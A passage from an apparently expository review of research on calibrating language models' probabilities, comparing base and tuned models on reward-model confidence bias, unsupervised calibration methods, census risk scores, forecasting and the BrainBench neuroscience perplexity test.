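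Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to avoid the bias by changing only the prompt. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. They argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. GPT-4o's results on the coin tests fit this argument, since the model could write out the right proportions but not sample from them. The method works on closed models, but it produces stated probabilities, which reward training can also distort.

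### Reward models that favor confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reports a direct test of how reward models treat stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues took answers from RewardBench, a standard test made up of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They added a system prompt explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

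When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. When the better answer carried a low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

The reward models had probably never learned what a confidence score means, because ordinary preference data rarely contain them. Suppose that, before reward training, a model would write "60%" in 40% of its replies and "90%" in 10%. If "90%" earns one more point of reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, training under the formula would push the model towards writing "90%" almost twice as often as "60%", whatever the question. This fits the rise in stated confidence that Leng and colleagues found after RLHF and DPO.

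Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train the reward model on the altered pairs, so that it preferred high confidence on the better answers and low confidence on the worse ones. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its score. If $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is the running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

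$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average. Both remedies lowered calibration error compared with ordinary RLHF for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On grade-school maths, the first remedy reduced Llama's expected calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

Neither remedy uses an answer key. The reward model determines which answers count as good, so the confidence still tracks approval. The second remedy is also flawed because its reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, stating 100% maximizes the expected reward; otherwise, stating 0% does. A scoring rule such as the Brier score avoids this because stating the honest probability gives the best expected score.

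### Borrowing confidence from the base model

The repairs described so far are meant to prevent the distortion or work around it with prompts. Other methods keep the tuned model's answers, which are usually more accurate, and use a base model to estimate how much confidence to place in them.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a temperature to bring the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. This requires a set of questions but not their answers. The first attempt left the tuned model badly underconfident, because the two models often give the highest probability to different options. Suppose the tuned model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.3. Raising the temperature can lower 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match is at an infinite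 temperature. A few such questions can make the fitted temperature far too high for all the others.

Their method, DACA, therefore uses only the questions on which both models rank the same answer first. On MMLU, it cut the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted to labeled answers gave an ECE of 0.097, though it was fitted only on MMLU's small validation sets.

DACA can use a base model other than the one the tuned model was trained from. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as a guide, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, from 0.212 to 0.070. DACA needs the tuned model's token probabilities, which are no longer available for several of the newest closed models.

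Luo and colleagues also tried DACA on three checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of post-training. Before correction, the ECE on MedMCQA was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. DACA reduced all three to between 0.046 and 0.060, so on this test it worked about equally well after each stage.

However, using only the questions where the models agree can hide errors. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a hundred questions and is right on 70. The tuned model gives the same answer on 80 questions, 62 of them correctly, and a different answer on the other 20, 9 of them correctly. If DACA sets the tuned model's confidence to 0.7 on every question, the overall calibration looks excellent, because the model is right on 71 of the hundred. But 0.7 is too low for the questions where the models agree (78% right) and much too high for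 those where they disagree (45% right). A scientist consulting two models would most want a reliable probability on the questions where they disagree.

*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the base and tuned versions of the typical model disagreed on 29% of MedMCQA questions and 47% of MathQA's mathematical word problems. Its method keeps those questions but gives them less weight. If the base model gives its own favorite answer a probability of 0.4 and the tuned model's favorite 0.3, the support ratio is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The method multiplies this by the average ratio from one to four other base models. If that average is 0.6, the question gets 0.45 times the weight of one on which the two versions agree.

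| Average ECE | Uncorrected | Stated confidence | Reordering the options | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 tuned models | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.180 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA, 7 tuned models | 0.264 | 0.522 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

On MathQA, averaging the tuned model's probabilities over different orders of the options, which requires no base model, did as well as DACA. SupportCal did better than both, but it picks the combination of available base models that most favors the tuned model's answers, so those base models are not a neutral check. In labeling the sentiment of tweets, SupportCal's average ECE was still poor at 0.151, only slightly below DACA's 0.166.

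Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and one can convert the state after any layer into provisional probabilities for the options. On questions where the two versions agreed, these probabilities were similar at nearly every layer, and tuning had mostly inflated the final confidence. On questions where they disagreed, the probabilities diverged sharply at some intermediate layer.

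Their method, Dual-Align (also called DiCal), measures how evenly the tuned model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after that split. It then fits a temperature that makes both this spread and the final probabilities resemble the base model's. The more sharply the models split on a question, the more weight the spread gets. These are the results on MMLU:

| ECE | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted to labeled answers |
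|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align nearly matches the labeled method, even though it uses no correct answers. But DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align each produce a single temperature, which can make the average confidence right without restoring the ratios between the probabilities of different theories. A low ECE for the top answer doesn't show whether those ratios have been restored.

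### Free answers and reasoning models

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to questions without listed options. The tuned model writes an answer, and the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens serves as the confidence score. To save compute, a second version learns to convert the tuned model's final internal state into the one the base model would have had, which avoids running the whole base model for every answer. Unlike a temperature, both versions can change how answers rank by confidence.

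The results for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B varied widely with the dataset.

| ECE | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's own token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Base model rates the answer | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.296 |
| Temperature fitted to labeled answers | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.091 |

The base model's ratings always helped, but on the two harder sets they were still off by 25 to 30 percentage points. Average token probability measures how predictable the wording is, so a fluent false answer can score well. The success on TriviaQA may be partly because the model's accuracy there is about the same as the average token probability of its answers.

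*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) found that confidence taken from a base model was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models tested. In the Apple experiments, base models also lost their calibration when they had to reason before answering, so they may give unreliable confidence estimates for any answer that depends on a long chain of thought.

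Zollo and colleagues used agreement between samples instead. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so they drew only two answers to each of several hundred practice questions and recorded whether they matched. One pair reveals almost nothing about its own question, so they pooled pairs from questions with similar confidence scores. For example, if the model's ordinary confidence score is near 0.9 on fifty questions and the second answer matches the first on 35 of them, the method lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.7. It can then apply this correction to a new question after sampling only one answer.

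The method improved calibration across nine reasoning models and five sets of maths and factual questions, without using a base model or an answer key. With enough practice questions, the adjusted score provably matches the rate at which the model agrees with itself. It matches the rate of correct answers only to the extent that self-agreement does, so the method can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

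### Retraining the probabilities

If reward training distorts probabilities because it drops the $-\log p$ penalty, more training with that penalty should reduce the distortion. *Restoring Calibration* tested this on four models trained with RLHF or DPO. Its calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and applies the penalty only to the letter of the correct answer. A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a term that penalizes miscalibration. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Tulu, a DPO-trained model, on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

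| | ECE, top answer | ECE, all four options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.195 | 0.095 | 62% |
| Fitted temperature | 0.113 | 0.034 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.024 | 0.058 | 64% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 0.090 | 0.077 | 83% |

In each of the four models, fine-tuning on answers gave by far the best confidence in the top answer, but the fitted temperature gave better probabilities across all four options. The paper emphasizes the top answer, but Bayes' rule needs a probability for every rival hypothesis, so the simpler method of fitting a temperature may produce the better prior on familiar kinds of question.

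Fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar questions. On ARC-Challenge, school science questions that the models had not trained on, it beat the fitted temperature for three of the four models when calibration was measured across all options, and for two of the four when it was measured only on the top answer. For Olmo 2 7B, the ECE for the top answer was 0.023 after fine-tuning and 0.116 with the fitted temperature.

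In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) started from the base model and replaced ordinary instruction tuning. They collected more than 90 tasks in which the right response is a distribution. The outputs include answers from individual survey respondents, draws from a normal distribution and poems in a given form. Each training text describes a task and then lists many outputs in random order. The model learns by predicting each output from the description and the outputs before it, under the usual $-\log p$ penalty. It sees each text only once, which avoids the overconfidence that repeated passes can cause.

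In one of the tests on new tasks, Gemma 3 12B had to predict how a person would answer a World Values Survey question, given some of that person's other answers. The last column converts the average penalty into the probability the model typically gave the person's real answer.

| Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy | Average $-\log p$ | Typical probability of the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.22 |
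| Ordinary instruction tuning | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.02 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.26 |

The ordinary tuned model picked the right answer almost as often as the others, so it had lost little of its knowledge about people. But when it was wrong, it had assigned almost no probability to the right answer.

Across five such multiple-choice tasks and three model families, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower average penalty than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. It was the best calibrated of the three versions in 9 of 15. The improvement was mostly in the probabilities, since accuracy matched the base model's in 10 comparisons, rose in 3 and fell in 2.

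Sorensen and colleagues also found that ordinary instruction tuning makes models worse at learning from examples in the prompt that conflict with their priors. Accuracy on their tasks fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons with the base model and rose in only 7, even though they scored each tuned model using its best of three prompt formats. On general tests of ability, tuning helped more often than it hurt. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that tuning gives models priors too strong for a few examples to override. This would be a serious fault in a model that had to update on experimental results.

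Most of the target distributions in Spectrum Tuning describe what people say or choose, not what is true. If 80% of biologists believe a theory, its probability could reasonably be 0.95 or 0.4, depending on how good their reasons are.

### What each repair needs

The studies tested these repairs on exam questions, trivia, mathematics, surveys, creative writing and similar tasks, but not on open scientific questions. The repairs also have different requirements, and a scientist using a closed model can rule out most of them immediately.

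| Repair | Base model | Labeled answers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | No | No | None |
| Correcting the reward | No | No | Preference data or a reward model, and a new RLHF run |
| DACA | Yes, any suitable one | No | Token probabilities |
| SupportCal | Yes, its own and others | No | Token probabilities |
| Dual-Align | Yes, its own | No | Internal states of both models |
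| BaseCal | Yes, its own | No | Internal states, for the cheaper version |
| Agreement between two samples | No | No | Practice questions and a confidence score |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | No | Yes, 3,000 | The tuned model's weights |
| Spectrum Tuning | Yes, as the starting point | No, but samples from the target distributions | The base model's weights |

Methods that use a base model's confidence to correct a tuned model assume that the base model is calibrated on the questions at hand. Researchers have checked this on questions with known answers, but open questions have no labels for checking it directly. Any errors the base model makes about unsolved problems carry over to the corrected model.

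A researcher could fit the temperature correction to questions in the same field that experiments have already settled. But the training text often contains the answers to those questions, so the fitted temperature would be too low for open questions, whose answers the model has not seen.

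## Census outcomes and future events, where the answer is uncertain for everyone

Exam questions have known answers, so a model's uncertainty about them comes only from information it lacks. By contrast, some 45-year-old electricians in Ohio earn more than $50,000 and others don't, so even a model with complete statistics on American incomes should give a probability between 0 and 1 that a given one does. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty that no further information could remove *aleatoric*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as its example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data would improve on a forecast of 50%.

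A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may be poorly calibrated on outcomes that are uncertain for everyone. Suppose a model always gives its favorite answer a probability of 0.95. On an easy exam, where it is right 95% of the time, it looks perfectly calibrated. On incomes, where the best possible forecaster might be right 80% of the time, it would be overconfident by at least 15 percentage points. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that a perfect system would solve every maths problem with a confidence of 1, whereas a forecaster's main job is to get the uncertainty right.

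A theory awaiting a test is already true or false, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic. But the published evidence doesn't show anyone which it is, just as an electrician's age and job don't reveal his income, although he knows it. In both cases, a good forecaster starts from the share of similar cases in which the claim was true. A model that has only learned to recognize accepted answers may not have learned that share.

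### Predicting strangers' incomes

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built a test of uncertain outcomes from American Community Survey data on about 3.2 million people. They turned each person's record into a short text listing ten facts, such as age, sex and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. Four other tasks concerned employment, a change of address, travel time to work and public health insurance. The prompt stated that the person was a US resident surveyed in 2018, because one set of probabilities can't be calibrated for every population at once. Theories rarely belong to such a clearly defined population, and the share of true hypotheses may differ considerably between published claims and ideas a model has just generated.

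Cruz and colleagues used models that are now old, but their design separates the effect of the checkpoint from that of the question format unusually well. They tested the base and tuned versions of eight models on data on 160,000 people and obtained the probability in two ways. In the multiple-choice format, they rescaled the token probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to one and averaged over both orders of the options. In the other format, they asked for a probability between 0 and 1, began the answer with "0." and took the model's most likely numeric token at each of the next two steps.

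The table gives the income results for the two largest Llama and Mistral models, with averages over all eight pairs.

| Income task | Base, letters | Tuned, letters | Base, number | Tuned, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, accuracy | 70% | 69% | 54% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B, ECE | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B, Brier score | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B, AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
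| Mixtral 8x22B, accuracy | 68% | 76% | 74% | 77% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, ECE | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, Brier score | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Eight pairs, average ECE | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Eight pairs, average Brier score | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With lettered options, tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in six of the eight pairs. Two small Gemma models account for most of the average rise, because their tuned versions assigned everyone a very high probability of being in the high-income group. Over the other six pairs, the average ECE rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

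Tuning changed the direction of the error much more consistently than its size. Cruz and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy from its average confidence in the option it preferred. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, the result was −0.07, with an average confidence of about 63% and an accuracy of 70%. For the tuned version, it was +0.22, with an average confidence of about 91% and an accuracy of 69%. Both versions ranked people equally well, so in this model tuning changed the size of the probabilities without improving their order.

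The tuned models' scores stayed near 0 and 1 even when the prompt contained little information. Cruz and colleagues first gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's race and place of birth, then added two facts at a time. Both the base and tuned versions were less confident with fewer facts, as they should be. But the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version and from 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned one.

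When the researchers asked for a number, the base models became overconfident, while the tuned models had roughly no overall bias. This only partly reversed the result with letters, because the tuned models did not become underconfident. A model with no overall bias can still be poorly calibrated, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and the tuned models' average ECE was still 0.21. Some tuned models did far better. The ECE of GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version, fell from 0.24 with letters to 0.05 with a number.

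On the employment task, asking for a number lowered the tuned models' average ECE from 0.26 to 0.08 and the base models' from 0.20 to 0.13. The tuned Llama 3 70B reached a Brier score of 0.14 there, slightly better than the 0.15 of a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) fitted to data on 2.9 million people. On most of the tasks, though, the written numbers ranked people slightly less well than the letter probabilities did. Models write only a few different numbers, which creates many ties.

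### Why a probability near one half is little help

An underconfident prior of 0.5 for every theory is as uninformative as Anna's constant 0.7, and it can also be far too high. If only one in a hundred candidate theories is true, a prior of 0.5 overstates the odds of each 99-fold. It then takes between six and seven independent observations, each counting two to one against a false theory, to bring that theory down to the correct prior.

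The base version of Gemma 2B comes close to this. With lettered options, it had the lowest ECE of any language model on the income task, at 0.14. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so a forecaster who gave everyone a probability of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.13 and a Brier score of 0.25. Gemma's Brier score was also 0.25, and its AUROC was only 0.62. On the employment task, its ECE was 0.01, lower than the logistic regression's, with an AUROC of 0.63.

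Llama 3 70B's base version is a better case, because small differences between its scores ranked people well. A researcher could widen those differences by lowering the temperature to 0.1, which turns a probability of 0.54 into 0.83. But temperature can't move a probability across 0.5, and some base models heavily favoured one option. The base version of Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.81 but an accuracy of 38%, which suggests that it gave nearly everyone a probability above 0.5. Lowering its temperature would push almost all of those probabilities towards 1. Correcting them would also require shifting the scores, and a researcher would need some known outcomes to tell how far.

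Asking a model for a number can create the opposite illusion, in which its answers look well calibrated but reflect only the overall rate. On the change-of-address task, the tuned Llama 3 70B had an ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to chance. Its Brier score of 0.20 was the same as if it had given everyone the average rate.

### Predicting what people choose

Later studies have compared how well base and tuned models predict human choices, where the right prediction is often a split between options. The largest, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer while bargaining. It measured how strongly each model's token probabilities correlated with what people did.

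The base model predicted better than its instruction-tuned version in 213 of 235 comparisons. It still did better about five times as often as it did worse when both versions got the same plain prompt, or when both got the tuned model's chat template. However, the tuned model predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries.

Shapira and colleagues favor the explanation that tuning moves predictions towards what people ought to do. In the one-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People roughly follow it in such games, but over many rounds they bluff and retaliate, so it predicts their behavior less well. If tuning has a similar effect on scientific judgement, it would help most where the accepted theory is right, but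 nobody has tested this in these games. Correlation is also closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration, so the base models' probabilities could still have been too high or too low.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used data from surveys and experiments to test how well models predict the share of people who chose each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means the prediction is no better than spreading the probability evenly. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were most divided. The benefit disappeared at a normalized entropy (a measure of how evenly answers are spread) of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

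Part of this pattern may arise because a base model that spreads its probability too evenly will look better on divided questions, as it did with fair coins, regardless of what it knows about people. Hu and colleagues also read token probabilities from the base models and stated percentages from the tuned ones, so the models differed in how their probabilities were measured as well as in tuning. They used stated percentages for the tuned models because these consistently worked better.

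### Paired tests on future events

Forecasting questions about real events would be a closer match to untested theories, but very few studies have put them to both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. Most test only the instruction-tuned version. In a well-known early example, *Are language models good at making predictions?*, dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 for probabilities on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Events that GPT-4 put at 20% happened 35% to 40% of the time, and those it put at 80% happened 60% to 75% of the time.

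Some readers of that post blamed RLHF, since GPT-4's base version was calibrated on exam questions. The commenter Sune objected that a model can have calibrated token probabilities and still write uncalibrated numbers. A base model that writes "70%" is predicting what an author would write next, so its forecasts should be about as reliable as the forecasts in its training text. The objection fits the census results, in which the base models were overconfident when they had to write a number.

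The most direct paired test is small. In *FOReCAst*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, and measured the models' confidence from token probabilities.

| | Questions | Accuracy, base / tuned | Modified Brier score, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 188 | 21% / 65% | 0.82 / 0.38 |
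| OLMo-2 7B | 145 | 51% / 59% | 0.44 / 0.41 |

Tuning helped both models, but this is weak evidence that tuned models are better forecasters. An accuracy of 21% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the first base model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The score is also unusual because it compares the model's confidence with a target computed from the crowd's final forecast, and the formula caps that target at 0.73 even if the whole crowd was certain and right. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25 or better, and none of the four models scored that well. Yuan and colleagues warn that the gains may not be statistically robust.

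Two other studies forecast quantities. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) had base and tuned versions of Meta's models, at two sizes, continue a series of numbers. The effect of tuning on forecast error depended on model size. The paper cautions that this result can't be attributed to RLHF, because Meta doesn't release the intermediate checkpoints, and that it might not hold when a model writes out a structured forecast.

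In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) tried both formats, having the model either continue a series value by value or give the whole forecast at once. Each of their 71 tasks combines a series, such as cash withdrawals from a machine, with text that matters for the forecast, such as a notice that the machine will be out of service. They drew 25 forecasts each time and scored the spread of those forecasts against the real values, where a lower score is better.

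| Average error | Base, continuing the series | Tuned, continuing the series | Tuned, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.236 | 0.539 | 0.286 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.910 | 1.974 | 0.290 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.995 | 1.937 | 0.463 |

Among the four models that continued the series, tuning more than doubled the error of two and hardly changed that of the other two. A few very bad forecasts probably explain much of the increase in Llama's error, because its average rank among all the methods tested worsened only from 6.5 to 8.2.

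Papers on training forecasters add little to the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models, since their "base" is usually already instruction-tuned, such as Phi-4 in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025). They do show that the kind of tuning affects calibration. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that standard reward training on real events can cause extreme overconfidence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) improved calibration by training on forecasting questions, and the improvement carried over to ordinary benchmarks.

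A fair paired test also has to keep later knowledge out of both versions. Post-training can add newer text, so the tuned model may have seen the outcome of an event that is still in the future for its base model. The *talkie* models offer a way to reduce this problem. Their developers trained a 13-billion-parameter base model only on English text from before 1931, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a tuned version, so anything from 1931 onwards could serve as a forecasting question. The tuned version may still have picked up modern attitudes, because a language model judged its answers during training. *Introducing talkie* reports only how surprising descriptions of historical events were to the base model. The surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Nobody appears to have compared the two versions' probabilities for those events.

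### How much depends on the readout

The checkpoint matters, since base models kept their large lead in the bargaining games when the researchers gave both versions identical prompts and read their predictions in the same way. But it doesn't determine the direction of the error. On the census tasks, base models were underconfident or close to neutral with letter answers and overconfident with numeric ones. In the forecasts of quantities, asking directly cut the tuned Qwen2.5 7B's error by a factor of almost seven but doubled the tuned Mixtral's. The method of combining several answers can also matter. Yuan and colleagues tested different methods on ten outputs per question from LLaMA-7B, an early base model. Their modified Brier score ranged from 0.29 to 0.62 depending on the method, while accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%.

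No readout is best for every kind of question either. Asking the tuned models for a number usually improved their calibration on the census tasks but worsened it on Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' exam questions, where most of the answers to be rated were false. A middling probability is seldom far wrong about a stranger's income. The census question is also about how common something is in a group, which people often write about, while the exam question is about whether one particular answer is correct. A scientific hypothesis resembles the exam question in its wording and the census question in its uncertainty, so neither result is enough to determine which readout to use for it.

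A correction therefore applies only to the checkpoint and readout it was fitted to. One fitted to an underconfident base model's letter probabilities would move them away from 0.5. Applying it to the numbers that the same model writes would make their overconfidence worse.

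## BrainBench and the choice between real and altered neuroscience results

A researcher can compare two rival findings without asking a language model any question, by measuring how probable the model makes a text that reports each one. This suits base models, whose only training is in assigning probabilities to text. The best-known test of the approach is BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of neuroscience abstracts in which one abstract reports the real result and the other a false one. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found that language models picked the real result more often than neuroscientists did, and that base models did slightly better than their chat versions. (Xiaoliang Luo, who led this work, is not the Luo who developed DACA.)

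### Choosing the less surprising abstract

The real abstracts were published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists kept the background and methods of each one and made small edits that changed its main result. They might replace "decreases" with "increases", or swap the roles of two brain regions. They also changed any later sentence that would have revealed the edit, so the altered abstract was false but coherent.

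Luo and colleagues gave each model the two versions separately and calculated the *perplexity* of each, which measures how improbable the model makes a text per token. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

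Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25 to the five words in "Blocking the receptor reduced anxiety", with each word treated as one token. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is $0.001^{-1/5}\approx 3.98$. The altered version replaces "reduced" with "increased", which has a probability of 0.1, and the other probabilities stay the same. The product falls to 0.00025 and the perplexity rises to 5.25. The model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, which is the one with "reduced".

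### Scores and checks

The 15 models tested averaged 81.4% accuracy, and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the human average. The human score was still only 66.2% for judgements from the fifth of experts who rated their own expertise on the item highest. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

Luo and colleagues sorted the 200 pairs into 20 bins of ten by the difference in perplexity between the two versions, and every model tended to be more accurate in bins with larger differences. They call this calibration, but their analysis uses only the order of the differences and never converts them into probabilities, so it is evidence of discrimination rather than calibration.

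Memorization is a concern because a model that had seen the real abstract in training would assign it a higher probability. Luo and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In one check, they compared a text's perplexity with how far a compression program could shrink it, since a text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorized. BrainBench didn't show this pattern, although the Gettysburg Address did. However, scientific papers known to be in a model's training data didn't show it either, so the check can't rule out that a model had read an abstract once. Luo and colleagues also found that abstracts published later in 2023 were no harder for the models than earlier ones. The later abstracts should have been harder if preprints of the earlier papers had leaked into training.

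The strongest evidence comes from models whose training data the researchers controlled. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. A version with 124 million parameters scored 63%, level with the experts, and one with 774 million parameters later reached 72%. These models could not have memorized the answers and had not been trained on general text, which suggests that patterns in the specialist literature are enough to match an expert on this test.

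### How much chat tuning costs

Luo and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six models: three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The tuned versions scored about 3 percentage points lower on average (95% confidence interval 2 to 4), or about six of the 200 pairs. TinyLlama, a much smaller model tested separately, scored 70.5% as a base model and 65.5% as a chat model.

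A difference of six abstracts would mean little for any single model, so the evidence depends on the consistency across models. The confidence interval makes that evidence look a bit stronger than it is, because all six pairs of models judged the same 200 abstracts and models mostly found the same ones hard. A different set of abstracts could shift all six differences together. The base models also did better on a second set of 100 abstract pairs, written by GPT-4, which adds some support.

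Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation hinders its scientific inference. A more modest explanation is that tuning preserves the model's knowledge but makes the probability it assigns to a text a worse measure of that knowledge, because tuning trains it to write an assistant's replies rather than journal abstracts. The researchers also used each tuned model's own prompt template where appropriate, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the format.

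An experiment on everyday knowledge favors the second explanation. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the log-probabilities of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", using base and tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of sentences. Of the nine comparisons, two significantly favored the base model, one favored the tuned model, and six showed no significant difference. The largest drop from base to tuned was in Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 82% to 73% on sentences like the nanny example. But when asked directly which of the two sentences was more plausible, the tuned Mistral was right 84% of the time, so it still had the knowledge. Asking directly was unreliable, though. Another prompt on the same sentences gave 50%, and the other two models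 did no better than chance with any prompt.

The perplexity method still works with newer models. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*, repeated the design with 100 recent abstracts on wastewater. Google's Gemma 4 scored about 81% and the 30 human experts about 77%. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 and a version of it that the team trained further on wastewater papers scored between 88% and 92%. But the researchers compared different models, and one model before and after specialist training, so their results don't show whether base models still beat chat versions.

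The evidence for that advantage therefore comes from models of the Llama 2 generation. Developers have since added RLVR and trained many "base" models on instruction data, and either change could alter the 3-point gap. Outsiders can't repeat the test on leading closed models that no longer return token probabilities.

### Reversed papers

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on the same neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, so that the conclusion came before the methods and every word was spelled backward. On reversed BrainBench abstracts, these models did slightly better than models trained on normal text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reverse-trained models had higher perplexities throughout.

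The reversed models' equal accuracy rules out the explanation that models score well by following the experiment from question to method and working out what should happen, because a reversed model can't do that. It can learn that certain methods, brain regions and results tend to occur together, because the association between the hippocampus and memory is the same in both directions. Some of what experts call judgement may also consist of such associations, so the result doesn't make the choices unscientific. It shows that the level of perplexity is a poor guide to what a model knows, since the reversed models had worse perplexities but were equally accurate.

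The models use more than the altered sentence. Their accuracy fell sharply when they saw that sentence alone, and putting it among sentences from other papers in the same subfield restored only part of the loss. Information about the particular study therefore matters, but some of it may reveal the result. Scientists write the background of an abstract after they know the result, and they choose the facts that lead up to it. An abstract that opens with the harm done by overactive neurons is more likely to end with a drug that calms them. A model could pick up on this framing without being able to predict the experiment's result from a plan written beforehand.

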